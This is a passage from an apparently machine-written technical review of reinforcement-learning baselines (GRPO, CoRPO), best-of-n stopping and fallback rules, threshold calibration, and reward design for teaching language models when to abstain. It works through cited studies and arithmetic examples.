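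In a study of recommendation systems, requiring a minimum score was not enough, and the benefit came from choosing the best reasoning trace above it. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) drew five reasoning traces for each training example and scored how much each one helped with prediction. Training on the best trace with a positive score gave results 27.1% better than training on a random trace, and 37.1% better than training on the first trace with a positive score. These figures imply that training on the first trace with a positive score gave results about 7% worse than training on a random one.

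### Raising the baseline to a correctness threshold

Policy-gradient training doesn't require selecting responses, because the advantage determines how strongly each one counts. The dispute is over whether a wrong response should ever have a positive advantage. With rewards of 0 for wrong and 1 for right, a wrong response never does, because 0 is never above the group mean. If every response to a prompt is wrong, all the advantages are zero, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that DAPO, a widely used variant, drops such groups. A wrong response can have a positive advantage when wrong responses can earn different rewards, as on prompt B.

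Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, propose to prevent this by replacing the group-mean baseline with

b = max( c, mean(r₁, …, r_G) )

where c is the lowest reward that counts as correct. While the model is doing badly on a prompt, the baseline stays at c and every wrong response has a negative advantage. Once the group mean rises above c, the method is the same as GRPO, so correct responses compete with one another.

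The researchers tested CoRPO by training an 8-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to coding and mathematics problems. The model saw one correct and one incorrect solution and rated each as −2, −1, 1 or 2. It earned 1 or 0.5 if it rated the correct one higher, and −1 or −2 if it didn't, so a threshold of 0 separated right judgments from wrong ones. In one example, the model preferred the wrong solution and earned −1. The group mean was −1.125, which is what seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 average to. GRPO subtracts the group mean from the reward, so it gave this wrong judgment an advantage of +0.125. CoRPO subtracted the threshold of 0 here and gave it −1. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of responses failed but still received a positive advantage.

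The next table compares the trained models. The first two columns show the percentage of problems that a model judged correctly at least once in sixteen attempts, and the next two show its average accuracy over those attempts.

| Trained on | Tested on | At least once: GRPO | At least once: CoRPO | Average: GRPO | Average: CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 87.8 | 87.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 |
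| Coding | Mathematics | 88.8 | 90.1 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 89.3 | 88.4 | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| Mathematics | Coding | 83.4 | 83.9 | 47.0 | 47.2 |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the kind of problem used in training and slightly better on the other kind. Garg and colleagues conclude that it generalises better. The differences are small for test sets of 196 coding and 157 mathematics problems, and the table has no error bars. In the first pair of columns, no difference exceeds about two problems.

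That measure also suits this task poorly. A model that picked one of two solutions at random would almost always be right at least once in sixteen attempts, so a higher score may only mean that a model's verdicts vary more. Average accuracy is more informative. It rose by 1.5 and 0.2 points on the other kind of problem and fell by 1.6 and 1.5 points on the original kind.

The threshold worked as intended because Garg and colleagues built the reward from known correct answers. With an ordinary reward model, per-prompt offsets could make the same threshold too high for some prompts and too low for others. If a team set c to 1.5 in the worked example, the baseline for prompt B would stay at the group mean of 2.4, and B1 and B2 would keep their positive advantages. The baseline for prompt A would rise from 0 to 1.5, so both good answers would get negative advantages.

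Garg and colleagues also suggest placing the threshold near the average reward on prompts of medium difficulty. This may help training, but the threshold would then depend partly on what the model can already do, as a percentile threshold does.

### Why negative advantages don't stop a wrong answer from spreading

Subtracting a truly constant baseline can't change the average update, for the same algebraic reason that adding a constant to every reward can't. This seems to conflict with the signs of the advantages. If every wrong answer to prompt B gets a negative advantage, we would expect training to make all of them less likely.

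Suppose the model can give only the four answers to B, each with probability ¼, and has one adjustable weight per answer. Drawing B1 changes its weight by ¾ of its advantage. Drawing any other answer changes B1's weight by −¼ of that answer's advantage, because the probabilities must sum to 1. The table compares the mean score of 2.4 as a baseline with the true floor of 3.5.

| Answer drawn | Advantage with baseline 2.4 | Change in weight of B1 | Advantage with baseline 3.5 | Change in weight of B1 |
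|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.6 | +0.450 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| B2 | 0.2 | −0.050 | −0.9 | +0.225 |
| B3 | −0.3 | +0.075 | −1.4 | +0.350 |
| B4 | −0.5 | +0.125 | −1.6 | +0.400 |
| Average | | +0.150 | | +0.150 |

With the floor as baseline, the update makes B1 less likely whenever the model writes it. But the model writes a worse answer three times out of four, and making those answers less likely makes B1 more likely. On average, B1's weight rises by the same amount as before, but the standard deviation of the change increases from about 0.18 to 0.31.

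To stop training from favouring B1, the team has to use the floor to change the data or the rewards. It could skip any prompt whose responses all fall below the floor, although it would then lose whatever the model might learn from the less bad ones. It could add a good answer, or an honest "I don't know", to the responses the model learns from. Or it could put the floor into the reward with the log-sigmoid transform, which, unlike a baseline, changes the gaps between responses.

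### How much the clamp changes the average update

CoRPO's baseline isn't quite constant, because it depends on the group's mean reward, which includes the reward of the response it is applied to. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) points out that a baseline can bias the update if it depends on the sampled response, but the bias is small for CoRPO.

To see why, we can fix one response's reward r and average over the other responses in the group. The baseline then becomes a function of r alone, h(r), and the average update is the same as if the reward were r − h(r). Raising r by 1 raises the group mean by 1/G, which raises the baseline by 1/G when it equals the group mean and leaves it unchanged when it equals c. So h(r) rises by between 0 and 1/G, and the gap between any two rewards for the same prompt keeps at least (G − 1)/G of its size.

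With eight responses per prompt, the clamp therefore shrinks a gap by at most 12.5% and never reverses the order. The ordinary group mean always shrinks gaps by 1/G, so the clamp never shrinks them more than the mean does. On hard prompts, where the baseline nearly always equals c, the average update is up to one seventh larger than with GRPO. This derivation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would make the update depend on the group in another way.

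Garg and colleagues discard groups in which every response has the same reward. With the group mean as the baseline, those groups have zero advantages anyway. With the clamp, training on a group of eight failed responses with the same reward would make all eight less likely, and discarding the group removes that effect.

On a hard prompt, the model might earn −2 in 95% of its responses and −1 in the other 5%, with a threshold of 0. If one response earns −2, there is a 70% chance that the other seven in its group do too, in which case the filter discards the group. A −2 response therefore has an average advantage of about −0.6, while a −1 response almost always has an advantage of −1, so the average update shifts probability towards the worse failure. This example is extreme, and the published results don't show how often such cases occurred. But because of the filter, the experiment's results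 reflect more than the difference between the two baselines.

Garg and colleagues argue that overestimating an advantage does more harm than underestimating it, because overestimates make the model settle too early on responses it already produces often. They don't claim that the group mean is wrong on average. To measure the errors, they drew 128 responses to each of 80 training problems and repeatedly resampled groups of eight. GRPO overestimated advantages in nearly half the groups, while the clamp never did so on medium and hard problems. On the hard problems, though, it did this by setting the baseline above the true mean every time. A fixed error in the baseline cancels in the average update, so their argument depends on what happens in individual steps, where an unlucky batch can change the model a lot.

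### Why studies of absolute baselines disagree

Niu, He and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *From Absolute to Relative*. They replaced the group mean with a fixed baseline, using 0.5 in GRPO and 1 in their own method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), which adds each response's rank within its group to the reward. Accuracy fell significantly in both cases and declined further late in training. The share of responses cut off at the length limit also became unstable.

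In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on science questions with rewards of 0 and 1, using a fixed baseline of either 0 or 1. With a baseline of 0, the model learns only from correct answers, and with a baseline of 1, only from wrong ones. Both baselines gave about the same accuracy on single attempts as standard GRPO, whether the training set had 8 questions or 1,024.

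The training objectives could explain the disagreement. The objective that Niu and colleagues describe divides each response's contribution by its length, and a constant no longer cancels after that division. With a baseline of 0.5, the update pushes down each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer four times as hard as each token of a 4,000-token one. On a prompt that the model always fails, the average update therefore favours longer wrong answers, whereas GRPO with the group mean would make no update on that prompt. This bias towards longer answers would fit the problem of responses hitting the length limit, though Niu and colleagues didn't test the explanation. Rahman and colleagues removed the division by length for their comparison.

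The second difference is clipping. GRPO can reuse a batch for several updates, and clipping stops a response from contributing once its probability has changed by a set amount. The limit on increases applies to responses with positive advantages and the limit on decreases to those with negative ones, so moving the baseline can change which limit applies to a response. Rahman and colleagues avoided most of this by training only on responses from the current model. Garg and colleagues made a single update per batch, so this kind of clipping can't explain the CoRPO results.

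RLRR is only partly relative. On tasks with checkable answers, it ranks every correct response above every incorrect one and caps the advantage of an incorrect response at 0.001. That cap is close to CoRPO's guarantee, and both require knowing which responses are correct. When Niu and colleagues left correctness out of the ranking step, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 47.1% to 45.7%. Their results are therefore evidence against a fixed baseline in their setup, but not against using an absolute standard of correctness in training.

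For writing tasks, which have no such standard, they replaced reward-model scores with ranks within each group. Results on a writing benchmark rose from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. These modest gains support the view that training can do without absolute reward levels on tasks with no exact standard of correctness.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

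The clamp in CoRPO gives every wrong response a negative advantage, and it also makes the baseline depend on the response differently than the group mean does. A small change would separate these two effects. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out that a baseline may be random as long as it is independent of the response given the prompt. The mean reward of the *other* responses in the group meets this condition, and so does the larger of that mean and c. Using the larger value as the baseline still gives every wrong response a negative advantage.

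| Baseline | Independent of the response? | Always negative for wrong responses? |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | no | no |
| Mean of the other responses | yes | no |
| Larger of c and the group mean (CoRPO) | no | yes |
| Larger of c and the mean of the others | yes | yes |

A team could train with all four baselines, using several random seeds and large test sets. It should make one update per batch, keep every group, and leave out the divisions by length and standard deviation. It should also multiply the learning rate for the plain group mean by G/(G − 1), so that its average update matches the others. The second and fourth baselines then have exactly the same average update, so any lasting difference between them must come from the noise in finite batches. If the benefit appears with the third baseline but not the fourth, it comes from the clamp's dependence on the response.

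As a further check, the team could increase the number of prompts per batch while keeping the number of responses to each prompt the same. This should reduce the effects of noise but leave the bias from the clamp. The team could then restore, one at a time, clipping with repeated updates, the filter for identical rewards, and the two divisions, to see which makes a fixed baseline harmful.

A test without training would take less compute. The team could freeze a model, draw thousands of responses to a few hundred prompts, and compute the average update under each baseline, with and without the filter. If the baselines give updates in nearly the same direction without the filter but not with it, CoRPO's results may be due more to the discarded groups than to the threshold.

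## When best-of-n sampling should stop, answer or fall back

Developers can get better answers from a trained model with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. They have to decide how the system picks an answer, when it stops drawing, and whether it returns the chosen answer or uses a fallback. A rule such as "stop and answer once a score passes 1.5" combines these decisions, but they depend on different properties of the scores.

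Picking needs only the order of scores within the prompt, while stopping and falling back both need more.

### When another sample is worth its cost

Suppose each extra answer costs c, in the same units as the score, and the best score so far is m. A new answer with score v helps only if v is higher than m, so the average gain from one more draw is E[(v − m)₊], where the subscript means that negative values count as zero. This gain shrinks as m rises. At some score τ it exactly equals the cost:

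E[(v − τ)₊] = c

If the best score so far is below τ, another draw is worth the compute. Once the best score reaches τ, no further draw is worth it, because the best score can never fall. A system that knows the distribution of scores should therefore sample until an answer scores at least τ. This is a special case of the Pandora's box problem, in which someone pays to open boxes containing unknown prizes and keeps the best prize. The economist Martin Weitzman solved it in the 1970s.

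If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gain at τ is (1 − τ)²/2, so

τ = 1 − √(2c)

With c = 0.02, τ is 0.8. One answer in five scores that high, so the system draws five on average. Its final answer averages 0.9, or 0.8 after subtracting c for each draw. The best fixed number of draws is six, which averages about 0.74 after the same subtraction.

Adding a constant k to every score moves the threshold to τ + k, so the system still stops at the same answer. The shift does harm only if the threshold isn't updated. If every score falls by 0.3 but the threshold stays at 0.8, no answer can reach it, and the system samples until its budget runs out. Changing the scale matters even if the system recalculates τ. Doubling every score while c stays at 0.02 makes each improvement look twice as valuable, which raises the average number of draws from five to about seven. The stopping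 decision therefore depends on the differences between scores, measured in the same units as the cost.

The stopping rule doesn't depend on whether any answer is acceptable. On prompt B in the worked example, with four equally likely wrong answers and a penalty of 0.05 per draw, τ is 2.8, or −0.7 measured from the floor. On either scale, the system keeps sampling until it draws B1, then stops with a wrong answer.

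### Stopping rules for language models

A real system doesn't know the distribution of scores for a new prompt, so it has to estimate τ from the answers it has drawn. Kalayci and colleagues exponentiate the scores, fit an exponential curve to the upper half, and compute an upper confidence bound on τ. The system stops when its best answer scores above the bound, so it draws more answers when the estimate is uncertain. To use the same cost on every prompt, they first convert the scores to acceptance rates, which measure each answer against the model's own 99th percentile.

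Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. In the efficiency test, the developer sets a target acceptance rate instead of a cost. For each target, they found the fixed n that reaches the same average acceptance rate and compared how many answers each method drew. For targets of 0.75 and above, the adaptive method drew 15% to 35% fewer answers, with larger savings at stricter targets. The comparison holds the reward model's scores equal, so it is evidence about compute savings, not about whether users would accept the answers.

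Drawing answers one at a time also keeps users waiting. Jacobson and colleagues use at most two batches and let the system decide whether to draw the second. They convert scores to percentiles with the CDF transform, so if the best answer so far is at percentile u (written as a fraction), the average gain from N more answers is

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

With u = 0.9 and N = 10, the gain is about 0.038. If the penalty is 0.002 per answer and 0.002 per second of waiting, a second batch that takes 5 seconds has a total penalty of 0.03 and is worth drawing, while one that takes 15 seconds has a penalty of 0.05 and isn't. The system predicts the delay from how long the first batch took, since a busy server is likely to stay busy for a while. The percentile at which it stops therefore falls as the first batch gets slower.

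Jacobson and colleagues measured how much computation and waiting their method saved while matching the quality of best-of-40. When waiting wasn't counted, the method saved 10.1%. A version given every answer's true percentile saved 25.0%, and drawing answers one at a time could in theory save almost half. When waiting was weighted heavily and larger batches took proportionally longer, the method saved 28.2%, compared with 9.9% for a version that ignored the measured delay. When the delay didn't depend on batch size, it saved almost nothing. The scores came from real models but the delays came from a formula, so the savings on a real server could fall anywhere in this range.

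*BEACON* (2025) also weighs the expected gain from another answer against the compute needed to generate it. It stops early when a prompt's scores are close together, since another answer is then unlikely to be much better. However, scores are also close together when a model keeps making the same mistake, so the rule may treat a prompt the model can't answer like one it has already answered well.

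### Comparing the best answer with the fallback

The stopping calculation can treat a fallback as an answer the system already has. Let f be the fallback's value on the prompt's score scale, after a deduction for what it uses, such as a specialist's time. If f is at least τ, the system should use the fallback at once, because sampling isn't worthwhile. Otherwise, it should sample until an answer reaches τ.

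If each draw carries a penalty of 0.05, the honest "I don't know" on prompt B is worth 3.5, which is more than τ (2.8), so the system should fall back without drawing any answers. On prompt A, "I don't know" is worth −1.5, which is less than τ (0.8), so the system should sample until it draws A1. In practice, τ isn't known in advance and the number of draws is limited. The system has to estimate from its first few answers whether a prompt is hard, and fall back if no answer within that limit beats f.

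*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison while the model is still writing. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the fallback earns a fixed reward in between. The system switches to the fallback as soon as the expected reward of continuing drops below the fallback's reward. With these rewards, the expected reward is the probability that the finished answer will be correct, which a small network estimates from the language model's internal activations. The decision needs the most demanding grade of information, because the fallback's value has to be on the same scale as a probability.

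The method works best on hard problems. Phi-3, a small model, solves only 16% of the competition mathematics problems in OlympiadBench. When the system fell back on 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. But this means the model correctly answered only 6.4% of all the problems, down from 16%. Falling back this often is worthwhile if the fallback is worth more than about 0.11 on the problems it receives, for instance because a stronger model would solve more than 11% of them at no extra cost.

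Sometimes the fallback is scarce, and a team has to choose which prompts to send to its few specialists. That choice compares scores across prompts, so per-prompt offsets can mislead, though in practice they may also contain useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six reward models to pick the best 30% of 1,512 answers to 378 prompts. Answers picked by raw score had an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt lowered the average helpfulness of the picked answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

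All six models lost quality this way, including the three trained on comparisons. The raw scores from those three must therefore reflect some real differences in quality between prompts, even though the comparison loss doesn't require this. A team that can use its fallback on only a limited number of prompts could lose that information by switching to percentiles. However, the experiment selected answers rather than prompts, and a useful ranking across prompts doesn't show what score an answer needs to be acceptable.

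### Why more samples let through more bad answers

If 16 bad answers each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 56%. With 32 answers, it rises to 81%. To keep that chance at 5% with 32 answers, each answer's chance of passing has to fall to 1 − 0.95^(1/32), or about 0.16%.

Real mistakes are correlated. If a reward model accepts one version of a wrong answer, it will probably accept the others too. In the extreme case, either all the answers to a prompt pass or none do, and the chance of accepting a bad one stays at 5% however many the system draws. Using several judges may not help much either, because they can make the same mistakes. Iyengar (2026) found in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that a third of the wrong answers in one set of mathematics problems each passed at least six of eight AI judges.

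Iyengar also derives a formula that includes good answers. Let p be the chance that an answer is correct, t the chance that a correct answer passes the check, and e the chance that a wrong one does. Any given answer passes with probability s = tp + e(1 − p). If the system draws n answers and returns a random one of those that pass, it returns a correct answer with probability

(tp/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

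The first factor is the share of passing answers that are correct, and the second is the chance that at least one answer passes. Only the second grows with n. The table applies the formula with t = 90% and e = 5% to easy prompts, where half the model's answers are correct, and hard prompts, where 1% are.

| Prompts | Answers drawn | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Falls back |
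|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 45.0% | 2.5% | 52.5% |
| Easy | 32 | 94.7% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Hard | 1 | 0.9% | 5.0% | 94.1% |
| Hard | 32 | 13.1% | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Half of each | 1 | 23.0% | 3.7% | 73.3% |
| Half of each | 32 | 53.9% | 38.8% | 7.3% |

Extra samples mostly turn fallbacks into correct answers on easy prompts and into wrong answers on hard ones. The share of returned answers that are wrong stays constant within each kind of prompt. Across the mixture it rises from 14% to 42%, because the system falls back on almost every hard prompt with one draw but answers most of them with 32.

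According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), a check that rejects correct answers only slows the system down, because further samples make up for it, but a check that accepts wrong answers limits accuracy no matter how many samples are drawn. For the hard prompts in the table, that limit is about 15%.

Returning the highest-scoring answer instead of a random one that passed can raise or lower accuracy. With many samples, accuracy depends on how often the highest-scoring answers are correct. In Iyengar's comparison, the answer with the highest combined score was correct 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for answers selected by AI judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct about 43% of the time, less often than the answer selected by a single judge.

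A cutoff calibrated on single answers has the same problem. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, set such cutoffs for small open models on school mathematics problems, then applied them to the best of 32 answers. In three of the four cases that produced a cutoff, the error rate among accepted answers was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target.

### Raising the threshold as n grows

The obvious remedy is to require a higher score when the system draws more answers. Rho and Lee do this in an algorithm that draws answers in batches. With a limit of 32 answers and batches of 16, it works as follows.

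1. Draw 16 answers, score them and find the best.
2. Return the best answer if its score exceeds the threshold for 16 draws.
3. Otherwise, draw 16 more and find the best of all 32.
4. Return that answer if its score exceeds the higher threshold for 32 draws. If it doesn't, use the fallback.

In the last step, a developer can also choose to return the best answer anyway, but that gives up the protection.

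To set the thresholds, Rho and Lee collect scores from hard prompts, where few answers are acceptable. Let F(r) be the share of these scores that are no higher than r. Their reward model has an outside option as its zero, so F(0) is the chance that a single answer fails. The threshold for n answers, τₙ, makes the best of n fail equally often:

F(τₙ)ⁿ = F(0)

If 5% of single answers to hard prompts score above 0, only 0.16% score above the threshold for 32 answers, as in the earlier calculation. In Rho and Lee's experiment, the threshold was 0.26 for 4 answers, 0.38 for 8, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

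These thresholds control the error at each check, but the system checks more than once. If bad answers are independent and the baseline is 5%, the total chance of accepting a bad answer is 7.4% with two batches of 16 and 13% with eight batches of 4. Using the final threshold of 0.75 at every check would keep the total at 5%, but the system would stop early less often.

A more serious weakness is that Rho and Lee use the reward model itself to choose the hard prompts. They draw 150 answers to each candidate prompt and call the prompt hard if a statistical test shows that fewer than 5% of its answers are likely to score above 0. If the reward model wrongly gives many bad answers scores above 0, the prompt doesn't count as hard, so the calibration leaves out the prompts where a system most needs protection.

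A team that only wants more correct answers can also benefit from stricter thresholds as n grows. Iyengar tested this on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with an AI checker that estimated whether each proposed fix was right. With a single attempt, rejecting fixes rated below 50% lowered the share of solved bugs from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system had no other attempt to fall back on. The best policy accepted any fix with one attempt, applied a lenient cutoff with two, and applied a stricter one with four or more.

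A team also has to reset its thresholds when it changes the language model. For 16 of 19 reward models, Iyengar found that wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. After he adjusted each threshold so that 90% of the model's correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of 19, which is what chance would produce. The larger model's correct and wrong answers had both scored higher.

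### The film-review experiment

Rho and Lee tested their algorithm in the film-review simulation described earlier, which uses a sentiment classifier in place of human raters. They used Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model they had trained to continue reviews in a positive tone. A continuation counted as good if the classifier gave it a more than 50% probability of being positive.

With ordinary best-of-n sampling, the number of bad continuations that the reward model scored above 0 rose from 104 with one sample to 210 with 32. The average true quality also rose, so a developer watching only the average would have missed the problem. The next table compares ordinary sampling with two versions of the batch algorithm. The *guardrail* uses the rising thresholds, and the *accelerator* stops as soon as an answer scores above 0.

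| | Ordinary best of 32 | Guardrail, two batches of 16 | Accelerator, two batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 | 1,510 |
| Good answers rejected | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Bad answers accepted | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Bad answers rejected | 177 | 336 | 192 |
| Share of good answers accepted (recall) | 95.4% | 65.7% | 95.4% |
| Share of accepted answers that were bad | 12.0% | 5.6% | 13.0% |

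The guardrail cut false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63. The accelerator reduced the average running time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds but accepted slightly more bad answers than ordinary sampling. Each column totals 2,000 cases, although the text describes a test on 1,000 prompts. This mismatch doesn't affect the percentages, but it leaves their precision unclear.

Rho and Lee emphasise the 70% reduction and the small drop in average quality, from 0.486 to 0.466, but recall also fell, from 95.4% to 65.7%. The guardrail rejected 884 answers, 548 of which were good. Compared with ordinary sampling, it avoided 147 bad answers and lost 486 good ones, or about 3.3 good answers for each bad one. The guardrail is therefore worthwhile only if, relative to the fallback, a bad answer does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a good answer does good. That might be true for a medical service, but it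 probably isn't for a tool that drafts film reviews.

The experiment also doesn't compare batches with drawing all 32 answers at once and accepting the best only if it scores above 0.75. The single draw would probably reduce false acceptances at least as much, since the guardrail's first check accepts any answer above 0.60. If so, the improvement in reliability would come from the stricter threshold, and batches would only make the system faster.

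### Recognising that every candidate is wrong

*GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla et al., 2026) lets an AI judge reject all the candidates without using a numerical threshold. Four AI agents write programs that answer questions about a table of data, and a judge compares the results in pairs until two remain. A final check then picks one of the two or rejects both and sends the agents back to try again. The same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model writes the programs, compares the results and runs the final check.

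Picariello and colleagues graded every candidate in 263 such decisions. In 204 of them, at least one candidate was correct, and the system picked a correct one 86.3% of the time. In the other 59, every candidate was wrong, and the system rejected the whole set 6 times (10.2%). It also rejected 11 of the 204 sets that contained a correct answer (5.4%). So 11 of its 17 rejections were mistakes, and with so few rejections, the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

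So the system was good at choosing between answers but could barely tell when none was good enough. Part of the reason may be that the same model wrote and judged the programs. Picariello and colleagues think most of the remaining errors came from misreading the question, and a judge that misreads it in the same way won't notice the error. A stronger or independent judge might do better. Still, letting a system reject every answer isn't enough to make it do so at the right times.

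### A test with human labels

Rho and Lee's thresholds need testing against people's judgments of what is acceptable. The test should use current language models and real requests, including some that the models can't answer. People should also identify the hard prompts, with experts judging the technical ones, so that the test includes prompts where the reward model scores convincing mistakes as acceptable.

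The test should compare the guardrail with ordinary best-of-n, with a cutoff calibrated on single answers, and with a cutoff calibrated on the best of n. For each method, it should measure false acceptances on hard prompts at several values of n and the share of good answers rejected. Rho and Lee's claim would hold up if false acceptances stayed level as n rose from 1 to 32 while the system still answered most of the prompts it could answer well. The guardrail would be worth its extra complexity only if it also beat the cutoff calibrated on the best of n, by running faster or keeping more good answers.

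Collecting enough labels for such a test is practical. A team needs about 430 hard prompts per setting to tell a false-acceptance rate of 5% from one of 10%, by the usual calculation. Certifying a limit on the share of bad answers among those accepted can take fewer. Balaji calculates that a team choosing among 20 cutoffs needs at least 51 accepted answers with no errors to certify a 10% limit with 90% confidence, and at least 104 for a 5% limit. If 5% of the accepted answers are bad, certifying the 10% limit takes about 195.

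Raters should judge the fallback as well as the answers. Rejecting 548 good answers does little harm if a specialist replies within a minute, but a lot if the user gets nothing.

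## When a model should refuse or ask for clarification

The guardrail in the film-review experiment discarded answers that scored too low. A language model can also learn to write "I don't know" if training rewards refusing more than answering badly. Learning when to refuse depends only on how the rewards for refusing and answering compare, whereas an external cutoff needs a score that means the same thing on every prompt.

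### The break-even chance of being right

Suppose training pays c for a correct answer, w for a wrong one and a for "I don't know". If the model has a chance q of being right, answering earns qc + (1 − q)w on average. That is more than a whenever

q > (a − w) / (c − w)

The numerator of the fraction is the reward for refusing minus the reward for a wrong answer, and the denominator is the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one. Adding a constant to all three rewards changes neither difference, but adding it only to the two rewards for answering changes the numerator and not the denominator, which moves the threshold.

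| Correct (c) | Wrong (w) | "I don't know" (a) | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0%, so always answer |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| 11 | 7 | 10 | 75% |
| 11 | 7 | 0 | −175%, so always answer |
| 0 | −4 | 0 | 100%, so never answer |

The last three rows start from the 75% rule. Adding 10 to every reward preserves the rule. Adding 10 only to the rewards for answering makes guessing always worthwhile, and subtracting 1 from only those rewards makes answering worse than not answering unless the model is certain.

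Refusal can be an exception to the result that policy-gradient training does not depend on where the reward scale's zero is. If a reward model scores both the answers and the refusal, any per-prompt offset cancels. But it does not cancel if the reward model scores only the answers and the developer assigns a fixed 0 to "I don't know". On prompt B from the worked example, all four wrong answers score between 1.9 and 3.0, so training would then teach the model to give them instead of refusing. If the reward model scored the refusal too, the refusal would get 3.5 and training would favour it.

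Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described this rule as the best way for a pattern-recognition system to decide when to decline to classify an input. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining, Chow's threshold is λ/(1 + λ). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating such a threshold in each test question, which would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some national exams have used similar penalties. Nine of the ten popular AI benchmarks that the paper examined use the scoring in the table's top row, under which admitting ignorance can lower a model's score but never raise it.

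In principle, comparisons can also supply the confidence threshold above which the model should answer. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" 90% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer 75% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gaps are ln 9 and ln 3, so the threshold is ln 3/(ln 9 + ln 3), or one third. But if raters can't spot wrong answers on an obscure topic and prefer them to "I don't know" 60% of the time, the threshold is negative and the model should always answer, however unsure it is. Even with good raters, the gaps measure how consistently people prefer one reply to another, which may have little to do with the harm a wrong answer does. A team that knows the harm is better off setting the rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" itself.

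### What happens when the reward for refusing changes

Telling a model about the penalty had little effect in 2025. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested eleven leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, and announced penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically refused less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% wrong. Newer models may respond better.

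Changing the training reward had a much larger effect. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong answer and 0 for a refusal. With λ = 0, 11.4% of answers were wrong and the model almost never refused. With λ = 10, 2.75% were wrong and it refused 34% of the time.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards on factual questions. One gave −1 for anything except a correct answer, and the other gave 0 for a refusal. Without access to search results, Llama 3.1 8B answered 63.3% of questions wrongly when trained with the first reward and 20.5% when trained with the second. Its correct answers fell only from 36.7% to 31.0%.

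In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept c at 1 and w at −1 and varied a, the reward for refusing, so the threshold was (a + 1)/2. They used multiple-choice medical questions and two small models, Granite 2B and Qwen3 4B.

A lower error rate doesn't show that a model refused the right questions. One way to check is to compare two versions trained with different rewards and look at the questions that only the more cautious version refused. If answers to those questions would have been right less often than the new threshold, refusing them was sensible on average. The calculation is approximate because it assumes that the two versions have the same knowledge and differ only in which questions they answer.

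| Model | Change in reward | Correct answers lost (points) | Wrong answers avoided (points) | Share correct among those given up | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal from −1 to 0 | 5.7 | 42.8 | 12% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | λ from 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 16% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | λ from 1 to 10 | 24.7 | 3.5 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3 4B | Refusal from 0 to 0.3 | 7.7 | 16.7 | 32% | 65% |
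| Granite 2B | Refusal from −0.25 to 0 | 31.4 | 40.4 | 44% | 50% |
| Granite 2B | Refusal from 0 to 0.3 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 71% | 65% |

In every row except the last, the answers the models gave up were worth giving up under their training reward. In the third row, the model lost about seven correct answers for each mistake it avoided. That trade is worthwhile if a mistake does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, even though it looks like severe over-refusal. It isn't worthwhile if a mistake does only five times as much harm. The trade in the last row was slightly unfavorable, but that result rests on about 21 answers because Jha and colleagues tested only about 100 questions.

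A small model can also react sharply to the reward for refusing. Granite refused 7% of questions when that reward was −0.25, 78% when it was 0 and 100% when it was 0.3. On open-ended mathematics, however, it almost never wrote "I don't know" before training, so there were hardly any refusals to reward, and it still never refused after training at −0.25. It began refusing after it was first fine-tuned on examples with "I don't know" as the answer.

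### How training can lose the threshold

The formula describes the best policy for a given set of rewards. Training doesn't always reach that policy, and one common step in GRPO can remove the penalty from the update.

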